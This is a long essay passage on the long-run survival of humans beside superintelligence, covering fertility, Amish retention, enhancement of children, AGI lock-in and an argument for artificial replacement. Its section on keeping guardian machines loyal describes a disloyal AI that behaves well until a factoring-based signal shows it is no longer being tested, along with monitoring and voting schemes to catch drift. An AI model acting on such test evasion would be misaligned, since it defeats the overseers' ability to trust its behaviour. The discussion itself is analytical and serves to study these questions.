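A population that stays on Earth and does not age must therefore keep its births very close to its deaths. If births fell too low, people might not notice for a long time. Suppose that ten billion people stopped ageing but had 1.6 children per woman, at around the age of thirty, as in many countries today. After five hundred years there would be about 15 billion people, but only about 1.3 million births a year, and one person in 600 would be under 18.

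Long life could also make low fertility easier to reverse. People who now wait too long to have a child could have one at 200, and those who enjoyed raising children could do it again. If one woman in ten had a child every fifty years and the others had none, women would average two children each over a thousand years, about enough to replace the dead.

### What present birth rates imply

Most people now live in countries with too few births to replace the population. Replacement requires about 2.1 children per woman in a rich country and about 2.2 worldwide, mainly because more children die young in poor countries. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that humanity has probably fallen below replacement for the first time (Marginal Revolution, *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). They put the 2026 fertility rate at no more than 2.19, against the United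 Nations' 2.23 (Kurs, *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*). They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056 (Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026), while the UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso have worked out what would happen if the whole world settled at birth rates that are already common. In an excerpt from their book *After the Spike* (2025) in Literary Hub, they write that at 1.6 children for every two adults, the population could fall from a peak of 10 billion to below 2 billion within three hundred years. In *With a Whimper* (2023), they estimate that if fertility settles at 1.66, fewer than 30 billion people will be born in the future, compared with 120 billion so far. By 2350 there would be only 20 million births a year.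 The exact rate makes little difference as long as it stays well below two.

A stable population of ten billion people who lived a thousand years each would have only about ten million births a year, and would be in no danger. Spears and Geruso worry about a shrinking number of people, because a catastrophe that a large population would survive might wipe out a small one. They expect something to stop the decline before it reaches the last couple, perhaps a disaster that made people poor again and so brought back larger families.

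A review in Inside Story replies that a dangerously small population is a thousand years away, and that we can leave the matter to our descendants. It may be closer than that. If the danger level is 100 million people, a population of ten billion would reach it in about five centuries at 1.6 children per woman, or nine at 1.8. That is still far enough away that we have good reason not to panic now, but it is soon compared with the ten thousand years humanity would have to last.

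Birth rates might recover by themselves, but there is no precedent for it. In 26 countries with good records, the average number of children that women born in the same year have over their lives has fallen below 1.9, and it has not returned to replacement in any of them. Government incentives do not seem to change this. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) finds that they can raise births in a given year without much changing how many children women have in the end. *With a Whimper* cites a forecast that gives a 90 per cent chance of world fertility staying below replacement until 2300. However, all this evidence comes from a few generations, and ten thousand years would include more than three hundred.

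### What machines might do to birth rates

Superintelligence could change people's reasons for staying childless. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the common explanations, such as income or housing costs, accounts for the worldwide decline in birth rates. They conjecture instead that modern life makes it hard to have a third child and easy to have none, partly because so much depends on formal credentials and large organisations. If machines did all the work, including looking after babies at night, a child would not interrupt anybody's career, and parents would have no reason to pay for years of competitive schooling.

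More money has not been enough to keep birth rates from falling so far. Aris reports that fertility in Singapore, one of the richest countries in Asia, fell to a record low of 0.87 children per woman in 2025, although the government spends heavily on incentives to have children. But no government has been able to offer parents both an income without work and unlimited help at home, so Singapore is limited evidence of what people would choose after superintelligence.

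Technology may also make family life less attractive. In Asia Times, Noah Smith argues that the latest fertility decline in rich countries comes mostly from people who never form couples, and he suspects phones and social media are to blame. He admits the evidence is mainly correlation, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think phones speed up the decline more than they cause it. Still, a machine that was better company than any human would compete with marriage much more strongly than a phone does.

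Sawyer's *New Paper* (2026) reproduces the conclusion of a study by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, who guess that only very religious societies will sustain even 1.8 children per woman. They add that AI or a shift in the make-up of the population could change this.

### Whether large families take over

A population's make-up changes when some kinds of people have more children than others. Childless people don't pass whatever made them childless on to a next generation, while people from large families tend to have large families. In a Danish sample born in 1968–69, people with four or more siblings made up 8.8 per cent of the group but had 15.1 per cent of the children born to it by the end of 1994. Collins and Page (2018) argue in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* that this pattern will eventually push birth rates back up.

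Their model is simple enough to follow by hand. If women average *f* children, the average child grows up in a family of more than *f*, because large families contain more of the children. Collins and Page assume that family sizes vary at random around the average (a Poisson distribution), and in that case the average child's family has exactly *f* + 1 children. If genes account for a share *h*² of the variation in family size, fertility rises in each generation by

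*h*² × [(*f* + 1) − *f*] = *h*².

Studies of twins and families put the heritability of fertility (*h*²) at roughly 0.2 to 0.4, and Collins and Page use 0.3. At that value, fertility rises by 0.3 children per woman each generation, so a country at 1.6 would be above replacement within two generations. They project world fertility of 2.21 children per woman at the end of this century, compared with 1.82 when they leave inheritance out.

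Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, in *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*, reply that if the passing of high fertility from parents to children were enough to sustain population growth, fertility in rich countries would have been rising for half a century. It has mostly fallen, including in the groups that have the most children. Between American women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, lifetime fertility dropped by about a fifth among both the religious and the non-religious. In data from 48 mostly poorer countries, it fell in all but two.

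They also show that a group can have large families and still shrink. Suppose women in a high-fertility group average 1.2 daughters, women outside it average 0.33, and 80 per cent of the group's daughters follow their mothers. The group keeps only 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 daughters per woman, too few to replace itself. Even if a quarter of the outsiders' daughters join the group, the whole population shrinks by a little over 1 per cent per generation. Mothers with many daughters would still tend to have daughters with many children, so the correlation that Collins and Page rely on does not guarantee growth.

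Collins and Page recognise that new ways of living could hold fertility down, and mention robotics, AI and virtual reality as possible causes. One of them, replying to Hanson on Overcoming Bias, said it was a fair question whether fertility would return to above replacement. Selection for wanting children takes time, and each new temptation affects people whose ancestors never had to resist it. Selection would therefore help least in the early centuries of superintelligence, when life would change fastest. If technology later levelled off, people who still wanted children despite the alternatives would have thousands of years to multiply.

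### Children who leave humanity

People who become uploads or some other kind of post-human leave the human population as surely as those who die. What matters for the next generation is whether they leave before having human children. Retention is the share of children born into a human community who stay in it and stay human as adults, and the community's size changes in each generation by a factor of roughly

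(children per woman / 2.1) × retention.

At 1.6 children and 90 per cent retention, each generation would be 0.69 times the size of the last, and eight billion people would fall to about one million in 24 generations, or about 700 years. At six children and 85 per cent retention, each generation of the community would be 2.4 times the size of the last. The table gives the retention needed to keep the population steady.

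| Children per woman | Share who must stay |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | impossible, even if everyone stays |
| 2.2 | 95% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 35% |

A human population can survive a small loss in every generation if births make up for it. If 1 per cent of the children in each generation left and women had an average of exactly 2.1 children, only about one-thirtieth of the population would remain after ten thousand years. But an average of 2.12 would prevent the decline.

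Human continuity also does not depend on the average for all humanity. If only the eight million refusers imagined earlier stayed human, but they and their descendants had six children per woman and 85 per cent of those children stayed human too, there would be eight billion humans again in about eight generations, if they had the room. One such community would be enough, but at least one would have to exist at all times, and every high-fertility group might eventually do what everyone else had done.

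The formula assumes that children come from parents who want them. A protector with artificial wombs and machine caregivers could maintain the population even if hardly any adults wanted to be parents. The children would be human, but if none of them had children themselves, this would be closer to manufacturing people than to human continuity.

### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group in North America who restrict their use of modern technology, are the best-known real case of high fertility combined with high retention. The demographer Cory Anderson told an interviewer at Penn State that Amish women have 6.1 children on average, and that about 85 per cent of people born Amish remain. Only 154 outsiders have joined in the past seventy or eighty years, so they add almost nothing to the population. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) checked the fertility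 figure against the Amish's own directories and a large government survey, and both gave just over six children per woman.

With these numbers, the formula predicts that the Amish population will multiply by about 2.5 each generation, or double roughly every 22 years if a generation is 28 years. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that the number of Amish rose from 318,390 in 2017 to 421,200 in 2026, which is almost exactly that rate. If that rate continued, there would be eight billion Amish in about 320 years.

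Nearly two-thirds of Amish children could leave in each generation without the population shrinking. According to The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000*, retention has risen during a century in which the outside world gained television, air travel and the internet. Perhaps those who found the outside most tempting left early and raised their children elsewhere. If so, selection can favour staying in the community as well as having large families.

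Amish fertility is less secure. Greksa (2021), in *Population Growth and Fertility Patterns in an Old Order Amish Settlement*, found that fertility in one Ohio settlement fell by about 1.7 births per woman between 1924 and 2014, although the settlement was still growing by 3 per cent a year. If fertility among all the Amish fell at that pace and retention stayed at 85 per cent, their growth would stop in about 190 years. Stone and colleagues see modest signs of birth control in the less strict groups and none in a sample that probably represents the strictest. The Hutterites, a related group who live in isolated colonies, once averaged about ten children per married woman. According to *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*, they strictly rejected birth control until at least the second half of the twentieth century. Their families have become much smaller since.

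### When the outside offers a thousand years

The Amish who stay in their communities give up a good deal, but not years of life. They use modern medicine, and Anderson puts their life expectancy at 81.2 years, slightly above the American average. A young person in a human community beside post-humans might have to choose between living to 80 and living to 1,000, or between an ordinary mind and one that could understand everything the machines were doing. No Amish teenager has faced such a choice, so the Amish retention rate of 85 per cent cannot be assumed to apply.

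Much of this difference would disappear if the community accepted treatments against ageing and refused only changes that would make people no longer human. Many more of its young people would probably stay, and it would need far fewer births to maintain its size.

Leaving humanity would also differ from leaving the Amish. Anderson says that people who leave the Amish tend to stay close to Amish communities, and in principle they can go back. Uploads might be unable to return, which could make cautious people stay. But a person who lived for centuries could reconsider each year. If 15 per cent of the remaining adults left every twenty years, only about three in ten thousand of the original group would still be human after a thousand years. These departures would not in themselves shrink the next generation if people had enough children before they left and those children did the same, so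 a community could last even after losing almost all its elders.

The Amish also live among people who have little interest in recruiting them. A superintelligence that wanted converts could study each child and make the offer that child would find hardest to refuse. Keeping 35 per cent of children might then be hard. But if superintelligences left children alone until they were grown, a devout or close-knit community could quite plausibly keep a third of them, which would be enough to sustain it if families had six children.

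A reserve with a fixed amount of land could not keep all its children if women had six each. But if two-thirds of the children left, the rest would be just enough to replace their parents. Such a community could last for a very long time while most of the people born in it became post-human.

### Who decides for the child

A baby can't decide whether to be enhanced, so someone else has to, and parents who wanted the best for their children might find it hard to refuse. If most parents accepted changes that made the next generation post-human, human births could end within a lifetime, even if no adult had chosen to stop being human.

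The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, which means adults should not close off important choices before a child is old enough to make them. An ordinary child can usually become post-human later, but a child whose parents have remade her brain may never be able to become an ordinary human. If enhancement works as well at twenty as in infancy, this is a strong argument for giving every child a human childhood first. The size of the human population would then depend on what those children chose as adults.

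The argument is weaker if enhancement works only when it begins early. Deaf parents of deaf children already face a similar choice, because cochlear implants best help a child learn spoken language when they are fitted in the first years of life. Waiting until the child can decide would also be a choice made for her. If her parents refused to have her brain altered, she might later want a kind of life she could no longer have, but agreeing might prevent her from living a human one.

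Refusing a child treatment against ageing would be harder still to defend. Courts in many countries order blood transfusions for children whose parents object on religious grounds, because they will not let a child die for the parents' beliefs. A majority used to living for a thousand years might feel the same about parents who let a child grow old. A human community could avoid this conflict by accepting the treatment. But the same majority might come to see an unenhanced mind as a serious disability and forbid parents to raise a child with one. Such a law, though meant to protect children, could end human births.

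Whether an unenhanced child could complain that her parents wronged her depends partly on how they would have enhanced her. If they would have chosen a different embryo, she would never have existed, so it is difficult to say that they harmed her by giving her a life worth living. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. If doctors could have treated her after conception, she can complain that she herself missed the treatment. She might have little to complain about if she enjoyed her life and could still have the treatment, but much more if she learned at forty that her last chance had passed when she was two.

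A community that offers its children a choice may also shape what they choose. The Amish baptise people only when they are old enough to ask for it, so in a sense every member has chosen. But most Amish children leave school at about fourteen, and some groups shun members who leave after baptism. In 1972 the US Supreme Court exempted Amish parents from a Wisconsin law that required children to attend school until sixteen. Justice William Douglas objected that the Court had weighed the parents' wishes without asking most of the children about theirs.

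The same conflict would arise in a human reserve. Teaching children little about the outside would probably lead more of them to stay, but it would make their decision less free. Honest teaching, a real chance to leave and a welcome for those who came back would be much fairer to them. Under such a policy, a community with three children per woman could lose 30 per cent of them and still replace itself. One with 2.2 could lose only about 5 per cent, so it would be much more tempted to stop people from leaving.

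## What it would take to hold a human world fixed

A human community that loses many of its children to the outside can still last, as long as its land stays safe and its rules stay in force. For the community to last ten thousand years, those rules would have to hold for about 360 generations. Political orders have a poor record over much shorter periods. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire about a century. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that such orders ended for reasons machines could remove: leaders died, supporters turned against them, foreigners invaded, and new technologies changed what people believed. An institution run by AGI might have none of these weaknesses, and could then pursue almost any aim for millions of years.

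### What lock-in means

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as an event before which the long-run outcome of some important feature of the world is notably uncertain, and after which far fewer outcomes have any real probability. The world can keep changing after lock-in. If a war between two powers settled whether the Earth would have a human population in a million years, the war would be a lock-in event even if the winner went on to change its laws every decade.

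The philosopher Toby Ord's definition instead requires that key aspects of civilisation become almost impossible to change. Whether they are depends on who might try to change them. A machine that protects a human reserve might be able to abolish it but never want to. The definition based on uncertainty avoids this problem, but its proposers admit that it doesn't distinguish a ruler who freezes society on a whim from a society that has reflected for centuries and is now unlikely to change its mind. Other writers use the word more loosely. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, applies it to anything, typically something bad, that stays stable for centuries or longer.

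The case that AGI makes lock-in feasible has three parts:

1. People could store a detailed account of almost any set of values for a very long time without losing any of it.
2. With enough investment, they could build an institution of AGIs that would very probably pursue those values faithfully until something outside stopped it, or until the values themselves told it to stop.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

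Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less certain that the machines would stay faithful, because they can't identify and exclude every way a machine's aims might change.

### Storing a purpose

Writing preserves values badly. The Bible does not contain enough for anyone to work out what its writers would have thought of genetic engineering, and nobody can ask them. With AGI, founders could store whole minds, either uploads of themselves or machines that had spent years discussing difficult cases with them. Later generations could then question these minds about situations the founders had not foreseen.

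A stored mind is a long string of bits, and bits occasionally flip by accident. Suppose each one has a small chance *e* of flipping between one check and the next. If the institution keeps three copies of each bit and restores whichever value the majority has, an error survives only when at least two copies flip. There are three ways to choose the two, so the chance is

3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³ ≈ 3*e*².

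With five copies, three have to flip. There are ten ways to choose the three, so the chance is about 10*e*³. If *e* is one in a thousand, three copies reduce the risk to about three in a million, and five copies to about one in a hundred million.

The next table applies this to a mind of 10¹⁶ bits over a million years, with one check a day. Each bit has a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of flipping on any given day.

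| Copies of each bit | Chance of a lasting error, per bit per day | Expected errors in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹¹ | 37 trillion |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻²² | 1,100 |
| 5 | 10⁻³² | 0.00000004 |

With five copies, the chance of even one wrong bit in a million years is about one in 27 million. More efficient codes can do the same with less storage. The institution could protect its machines' computations in a similar way, by running each step on several processors and passing on the most common answer.

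The calculation assumes that someone replaces old hardware and that the errors are independent. An earthquake can destroy every copy in a building at once, so the institution would keep copies far apart. Suppose it had five sites, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being destroyed on any day, and rebuilt lost sites within a day. The chance of losing all five at once at some point in a million years would be about one in 2.7 million. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack would be likely to erase the record.

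### Keeping machines loyal to the purpose

A preserved purpose only has an effect if someone acts on it. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give advanced AI a chosen aim, but Finnveden and colleagues think that lock-in requires solving only a relatively easy version of this problem, since human-level machines would be enough. An institution with no serious rivals could also use methods too slow and expensive for a company in a race, and its machines would only need to roughly share its founders' values. If nobody solves even this version, the likely result is a world ruled by machines with other aims, in which humans have no guardian.

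However, human-level guards might not be enough once superintelligence exists. A test works best when the tester is at least as capable as the machine and can recognise both its tricks and the harm it might do. An institution could forbid AI more capable than its own, or use many weaker machines to check each decision of a slightly stronger one. Both methods would be much easier to start before anyone else had a superintelligence.

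Even loyal machines might undergo value drift, a gradual change in what a person, an institution or an AI system aims at. People's aims change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Machines needn't age or respond to social pressure, but they do have to learn. If a machine stores its values separately from its knowledge, the institution could protect the values like any other file. But values and knowledge seem to be mixed together in humans, and if the same is true of AGI, learning could change a machine's values.

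One remedy is to go back to the original mind that the founders approved. If the guardian of a human reserve had to decide in the year 7000 whether people with a new brain implant still count as human, it could start fresh copies of that mind, brief them on the implants, and ask for a ruling. Whoever briefed them could slant the account, so the guardian would brief different copies in different ways and let them argue. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. For routine work, the institution could periodically reset each machine to a tested state before it changed much.

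Voting among copies can also remove random drift. If eleven copies judge a question independently and each has a 5 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them are wrong is about six in a million. But voting doesn't help against a mistake they all share. If one argument in a thousand misleads every copy in the same way, the majority will be wrong at least once in a thousand arguments, however many copies vote. The institution could use supervisors that see only what a machine proposes to do, not its reasoning, so that a corrupting argument would not reach them.

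Testing has a similar gap, because a disloyal machine could behave well until it saw something its testers could not produce. For example, multiplying two huge prime numbers is easy, but as far as anyone knows, recovering them from the product is extremely hard for an ordinary computer. A machine could wait until someone showed it the factors of a well-known product, and take this as proof that it was no longer in a test. To catch it, supervisors would have to read its intentions from its internal workings, or watch it closely whenever it met anything new. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a determined institution could eliminate internal drift for practical purposes, if necessary by stopping its machines from thinking about certain subjects.

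### Stopping rivals

A loyal institution could still fall to an enemy, so it would have to stop anyone from acquiring weapons of worldwide destruction, building a force to match its own, or settling a part of space beyond its reach. It would probably not have to control what people think, since it would depend on machines that public opinion did not affect.

The most extreme way to enforce this would be to have one machine watch each person at all times. In 2022, $10 an hour rented eight powerful AI chips, which together could probably do at least as much computing as a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the output of a $100 trillion economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. Even at the slowest of these rates, the bill would be about $3 trillion after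 thirty years. Finnveden and colleagues think that much less surveillance would do, because nobody can build a rival army unnoticed in a bedroom. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, since an attack on one central system might cause damage everywhere at once. (An institution with these powers could also become a tyranny that nobody could remove.)

### What could still end the arrangement

The institution could not plan for alien civilisations, which might be stronger than it when they met. Models of how such civilisations spread suggest that any meeting is probably billions of years away, so this matters little for a human population that hopes to last a million years. Physical limits are also remote. Complex life on Earth has one or two billion years before the Sun makes the planet too hot, and the universe will eventually run out of usable energy.

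Philosophy might end the arrangement much sooner. If there are moral facts to discover, every institution that kept thinking about ethics might reach the same conclusions, whatever the founders had wanted. Founders could hold their institution to a different aim only by forbidding it to investigate. Anyone who wanted a guardian for the human population would therefore have to decide in advance whether to leave it open to moral argument. If it were open, it might one day conclude that the matter in human bodies had better uses. Closing it to such arguments would make it keep its promise, but would also leave it unable to correct a mistake in that promise.

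Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by giving up progress altogether. Leaving aliens aside, they think a civilisation could more likely than not stay stable for a trillion years. They are judging what people could build if they tried, and they don't estimate how likely anyone is to try.

### Karnofsky's and Hanson's doubts

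Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, has argued that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he identifies lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of that case. He agrees that technology could remove many of the things that have frustrated emperors, including death, generational turnover, natural disasters, and the difficulty of knowing what everyone is doing. But he sees no particular reason it would end competition between societies. A government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad, and might have to keep changing to survive.

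Competition might stop if whoever first automated research gained a lead equivalent to several centuries, if the great powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if settlements in space proved easy to defend. Karnofsky is far from confident that any of these would happen, and he describes three long-run futures. In the first, governments fix whatever they like. In the second, competition fills the galaxy with the hardest-working and most aggressive beings. In the third, the future stays truly open, perhaps because people took deliberate steps to keep it so. The third could be dangerous for a human population over a million years, even though it sounds the most attractive, because the protection of humans would also be open to change.

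Karnofsky also notes that a society that rejects lock-in keeps getting new chances to choose it, while a society that chooses it even for a few years may never escape. So over a long enough time, some kind of lock-in becomes likely. But extinction is also permanent, so this reasoning doesn't favour humans. If each century brought a 1 per cent chance that someone would permanently secure the human population and a 2 per cent chance that it would die out, the population would have only about a one in three chance of ever being secured.

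In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson doubts that immortality leads to stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not die either, but it "consistently rots". He also thinks it unlikely that one AI project will suddenly get far enough ahead of the rest to take over the world. Lock-in by a dominant power would probably require something like this.

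The comparison with firms and nations is fairly weak, because they change largely as new people join and their founders are no longer there to object. An institution that could consult its founders at any time would be quite different. Software rot is a better objection. A program usually rots because the machines and other programs around it change while its own code stays the same. A guardian restored to its original state would likewise face a world its makers had never seen. It would have to learn about that world before it could judge anything, and the longer the world had been changing, the more it would have to learn. It could then drift as it learned, or make a ruling that no longer suited the circumstances.

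Hanson also worries about MacAskill's proposal that humanity spend centuries reflecting on its values before doing anything irreversible, under institutions strong enough to limit competition in the meantime. Hanson thinks values would converge much faster under such institutions than under competition, and that MacAskill overlooks how dangerous the institutions would be. The founders of a guardian for humans would face the same danger, since a power that could keep rivals away from a reserve could probably impose other things too.

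### How brief control could become permanent

Lock-in does not have to be complete from the start. MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are very likely to stay in power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty.

Doubling the length of each term greatly improves the odds of keeping control. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of losing control in each term. If every term lasts ten years, ten thousand years contain a thousand terms, and the chance of keeping control throughout is about one in 23,000. If the first term lasts ten years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, ten terms are enough, and the chance is about 90 per cent. Seventeen terms would cover a million years, with a chance of about 84 per cent. But to hold the risk at 1 per cent per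 term, the leaders would have to become safer as fast as the terms lengthen, for centuries, which nobody has ever done.

Forethought prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily not have happened, last for much of civilisation's future, and predictably change how good that future is expected to be. The concept is useful because it doesn't require anything to stay fixed. For instance, if defence has the advantage in space, the terms on which humans hold the Earth when machines begin to settle other star systems might matter more than anything humans negotiate later. MacAskill expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. He also thinks a single world power isn't essential, because machines could enforce a treaty between two countries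 indefinitely.

### From a stable institution to a stable human population

Finnveden and colleagues show how an institution might last, and their institution needs no humans at all. The extension of their argument to a human population in the rest of this section is not theirs. For such a population to last, someone would have to maintain at least five things:

- **The guardian's purpose.** It must aim to protect a population in which humans are born and grow up, and must never accept uploads, frozen embryos or a library of genomes as a substitute.
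- **Limits on competitors.** Nobody may become strong enough to take what humans need, and this includes people who have left humanity and their descendants.
- **Rules on leaving and on numbers.** Enough children must stay human, and births must stay close to deaths.
- **A habitable Earth, or a replacement for it.**
- **The human genome.** Evolution would otherwise change it a great deal over a million years.

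If these failed independently, and any failure was final, each would have to last about 72,000 years on average to give the population even odds of lasting ten thousand years. For even odds of a million years, each would have to last about seven million. But most failures would not be final. A guardian that still wanted a human population could repair a damaged climate, or help people have more children after a long decline. If the guardian's purpose changed, there might be nobody left with both the power and the wish to repair other failures.

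Its founders would have to choose the purpose carefully, because error correction would also preserve any mistakes in it. A promise to protect "everyone now alive" could survive unaltered for a million years but protect nobody for almost all of that time. A promise to keep humans in existence might allow the guardian to keep only a few hundred in a laboratory. The founders could reduce this danger by storing minds that understood what they meant, but those minds would share the founders' prejudices and oversights.

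The rules on leaving conflict with the limits on competitors. A fair reserve lets people leave, but a dominant institution cannot let them settle wherever they like, since a group beyond its reach could grow into a rival. The institution could let people stop being human as long as they stayed within its territory, or it could first take control of all the space within reach and then let them travel freely. Either way, the human reserve would be only a small part of what the institution had to control.

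### Disasters that machines would survive

Humans are more fragile than the institution that would protect them. Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a one-in-10,000 chance this century of killing everyone or causing a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. If the risk stayed the same, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that machines would do much better. They can't catch human diseases, and if an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption filled the air with dust, they could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

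The guardian would need about nine billion tonnes of dry food to feed eight billion people through five years without harvests, roughly three times the world's current annual grain harvest. It could store this in advance, or learn to make food without sunlight. It could also deflect asteroids. A million years would probably include about ten ice ages, if the pattern of the recent past continued. A far smaller human population survived the last one with stone tools.

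If everyone died despite these efforts, the guardian might still use stored embryos to start again. That would restore humanity after a break rather than keep it going, and the first children would have no human parents to raise them.

### Why new generations bring drift back

Many proposed methods for preventing drift involve eliminating death. A ruler who never died would need no successor, and a population that never changed would not acquire new opinions from its young. In MacAskill's essay, a Stalin who uploaded his mind in the 1950s could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Evidence on how much death matters is mixed. Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average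 dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

A human population can't use these methods on itself, because it continues only by producing new people. Karnofsky's digital societies could return to an earlier state whenever something important changed, but people can't. Every generation has to learn the population's values again, and some of its members will reject them.

If the guardian obeyed the people it protected, this drift would affect the guardian too. Suppose that each generation had a 1 per cent chance of voting to end the protection of humans for good. Over 360 generations, there would be about a 97 per cent chance that at least one voted to end it. If two successive generations had to agree, and their decisions were independent, the chance would fall to about 3.5 per cent. But over a million years it would be about 97 per cent again. The decisions would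 probably not be independent either, because the views that decided the first vote might easily last until the second.

Longer lives would slow this down. If people lived for a thousand years and had their children at an average age of 500, ten thousand years would span only twenty generations, and the two-generation rule would fail in only about one case in 500. But the same few people might then hold power for centuries, with hardly any young people to disagree with them.

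A regime could also shape the values of its citizens' children. Forethought expects that advanced enough technology will let people choose the preferences of their biological offspring as well as those of their machines. Humanity would continue, but a dictator could use this technology to make sure that nobody ever wanted to rebel, and could then stop watching the population.

A gentler solution is to separate the guardian from the people it guards. The guardian would not die or take part in elections, and its purpose would stay the same while generations of people changed their minds about everything else. This leaves people with no power over the one thing their survival depends on. In a footnote, Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution that aims to keep its power, obey a human population, and leave that population's beliefs alone. If a new technology made people want to replace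 the institution, it would have to give up one of these aims.

The founders could reduce this conflict by letting people refuse protection for themselves but not for others. Anyone could leave the reserve, even a whole generation, but no majority could vote to close it to a minority that wanted to stay or to children not yet born. The human population would then end only if everyone left. This arrangement is hard to call democratic, but many constitutions already protect some rights from an ordinary majority.

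### Keeping the genome human

Ten thousand years is a short time in human evolution, but a million is long enough for a new species to appear. A million years ago, our ancestors belonged to an earlier human species whose brains were about a quarter to a third smaller than ours.

Random mutations alone would not do much. At the present rate, they would alter about 0.04 per cent of the DNA letters in a human lineage over a million years, less than the 0.1 per cent or so by which two people now differ. Selection can be much faster. If taller people had slightly more children, so that average height rose by 0.7 millimetres in each generation, nobody would notice the change from one generation to the next, but after ten thousand years people would be 25 centimetres taller. That trend would have to stop long before a million years had passed, but in a million years selection could also change many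 other traits, including how people think and what they want.

Storing a record of today's genomes would be easy. The complete DNA of a million people takes up about as many bits as the stored mind described earlier, so five copies would protect it too. Keeping living people's genomes close to that record would be harder. The guardian could edit every embryo, but it would then be in charge of every birth.

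The guardian could interfere much less by adding some of the original genes back in each generation. Suppose one child in 25 were conceived with an egg or sperm cell that machines had made from the record. A fiftieth of the next generation's genes would then be original, so each generation would lose a fiftieth of whatever difference had built up. In the height example, the average would settle about 3.4 centimetres above where it began instead of continuing to rise. If enough parents volunteered, nobody would have to be forced. The founders might also decide that slow natural change was acceptable, and ask the guardian to prevent only deliberate redesign. That would preserve a human line of descent but allow it to become a different species.

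### Stasis or a limited guarantee

In stasis, a ruling power deliberately keeps technology, society or human nature from changing. This is the surest way to prevent drift, because machines that never face new situations have little to learn, and their original instructions still make sense. But the ruling power would have to suppress inventions, including medical cures, and discourage ideas that might lead to them. It would also have to enforce these limits everywhere, or people outside its control would soon have better machines than it did. Each generation would include curious and ambitious people with a reason to break the rules.

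A limited guarantee would fix a few conditions and let everything else change. The guardian might promise that a certain territory will stay habitable, that nobody can sell it, that anyone born there may live as a human and raise human children, and that anyone may leave. Languages, religions and governments could come and go. Machines elsewhere could develop in any way that did not threaten the territory or the guardian.

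The Shinto shrine at Ise, in Japan, is a small precedent. Builders have replaced its wooden buildings about every twenty years since the seventh century, except for a gap of more than a hundred years during a period of civil wars. Meanwhile, Japan has gone through shogunates, isolation, industrialisation and defeat in a world war. The custom lasted partly because it required so little of the rest of society. It resumed after the gap because people still knew what to build and wanted to build it, whereas a human population that disappeared for a century would need someone else to bring it back.

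The weakness of a limited guarantee is that its guardian has to keep interpreting it as the world changes. People may have children with a few artificial neurons, then with many, or with genes no human has had before. If the guardian thinks hard about each case, it may gradually reach a conclusion its founders would have hated, but if it refuses to think, it may end up protecting the wrong beings.

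Its founders could avoid much of this by choosing a crude test. They might count a child as human if she grew from a human egg and sperm, has no genetic changes beyond a fixed list of medical repairs, and has a living brain that is at least nine-tenths natural. Such a test would exclude some people whose neighbours considered them entirely human, and those people would need rights from some other source. But a guardian could apply it for a very long time without settling what humanity really is.

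## Whether the end of the human line would be a loss

People would guard a human population for a million years only if they thought its end would be a loss. If machines killed everyone, the loss would be obvious, but a peaceful ending is harder to judge. Suppose that over three centuries people freely choose to have fewer and fewer children, and that the last human dies at a great age among friends, most of them artificial. The artificial beings who succeed humanity are conscious, kind and much happier than people ever were. They look after human art and carry on human science.

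### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should aim for an ending of this kind. Sutton forecasts that machines will gain power, but Shiller's argument is about how good future lives could be:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for joy.
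2. It will be fairly easy to leave out the human flaws that make life worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.
3. If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively little cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Land, energy and effort are limited, and they would support better lives if they went to artificial beings instead of humans.
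5. Humanity could end in comfort, through ordinary deaths and fewer births, so replacing ourselves would cost us little.

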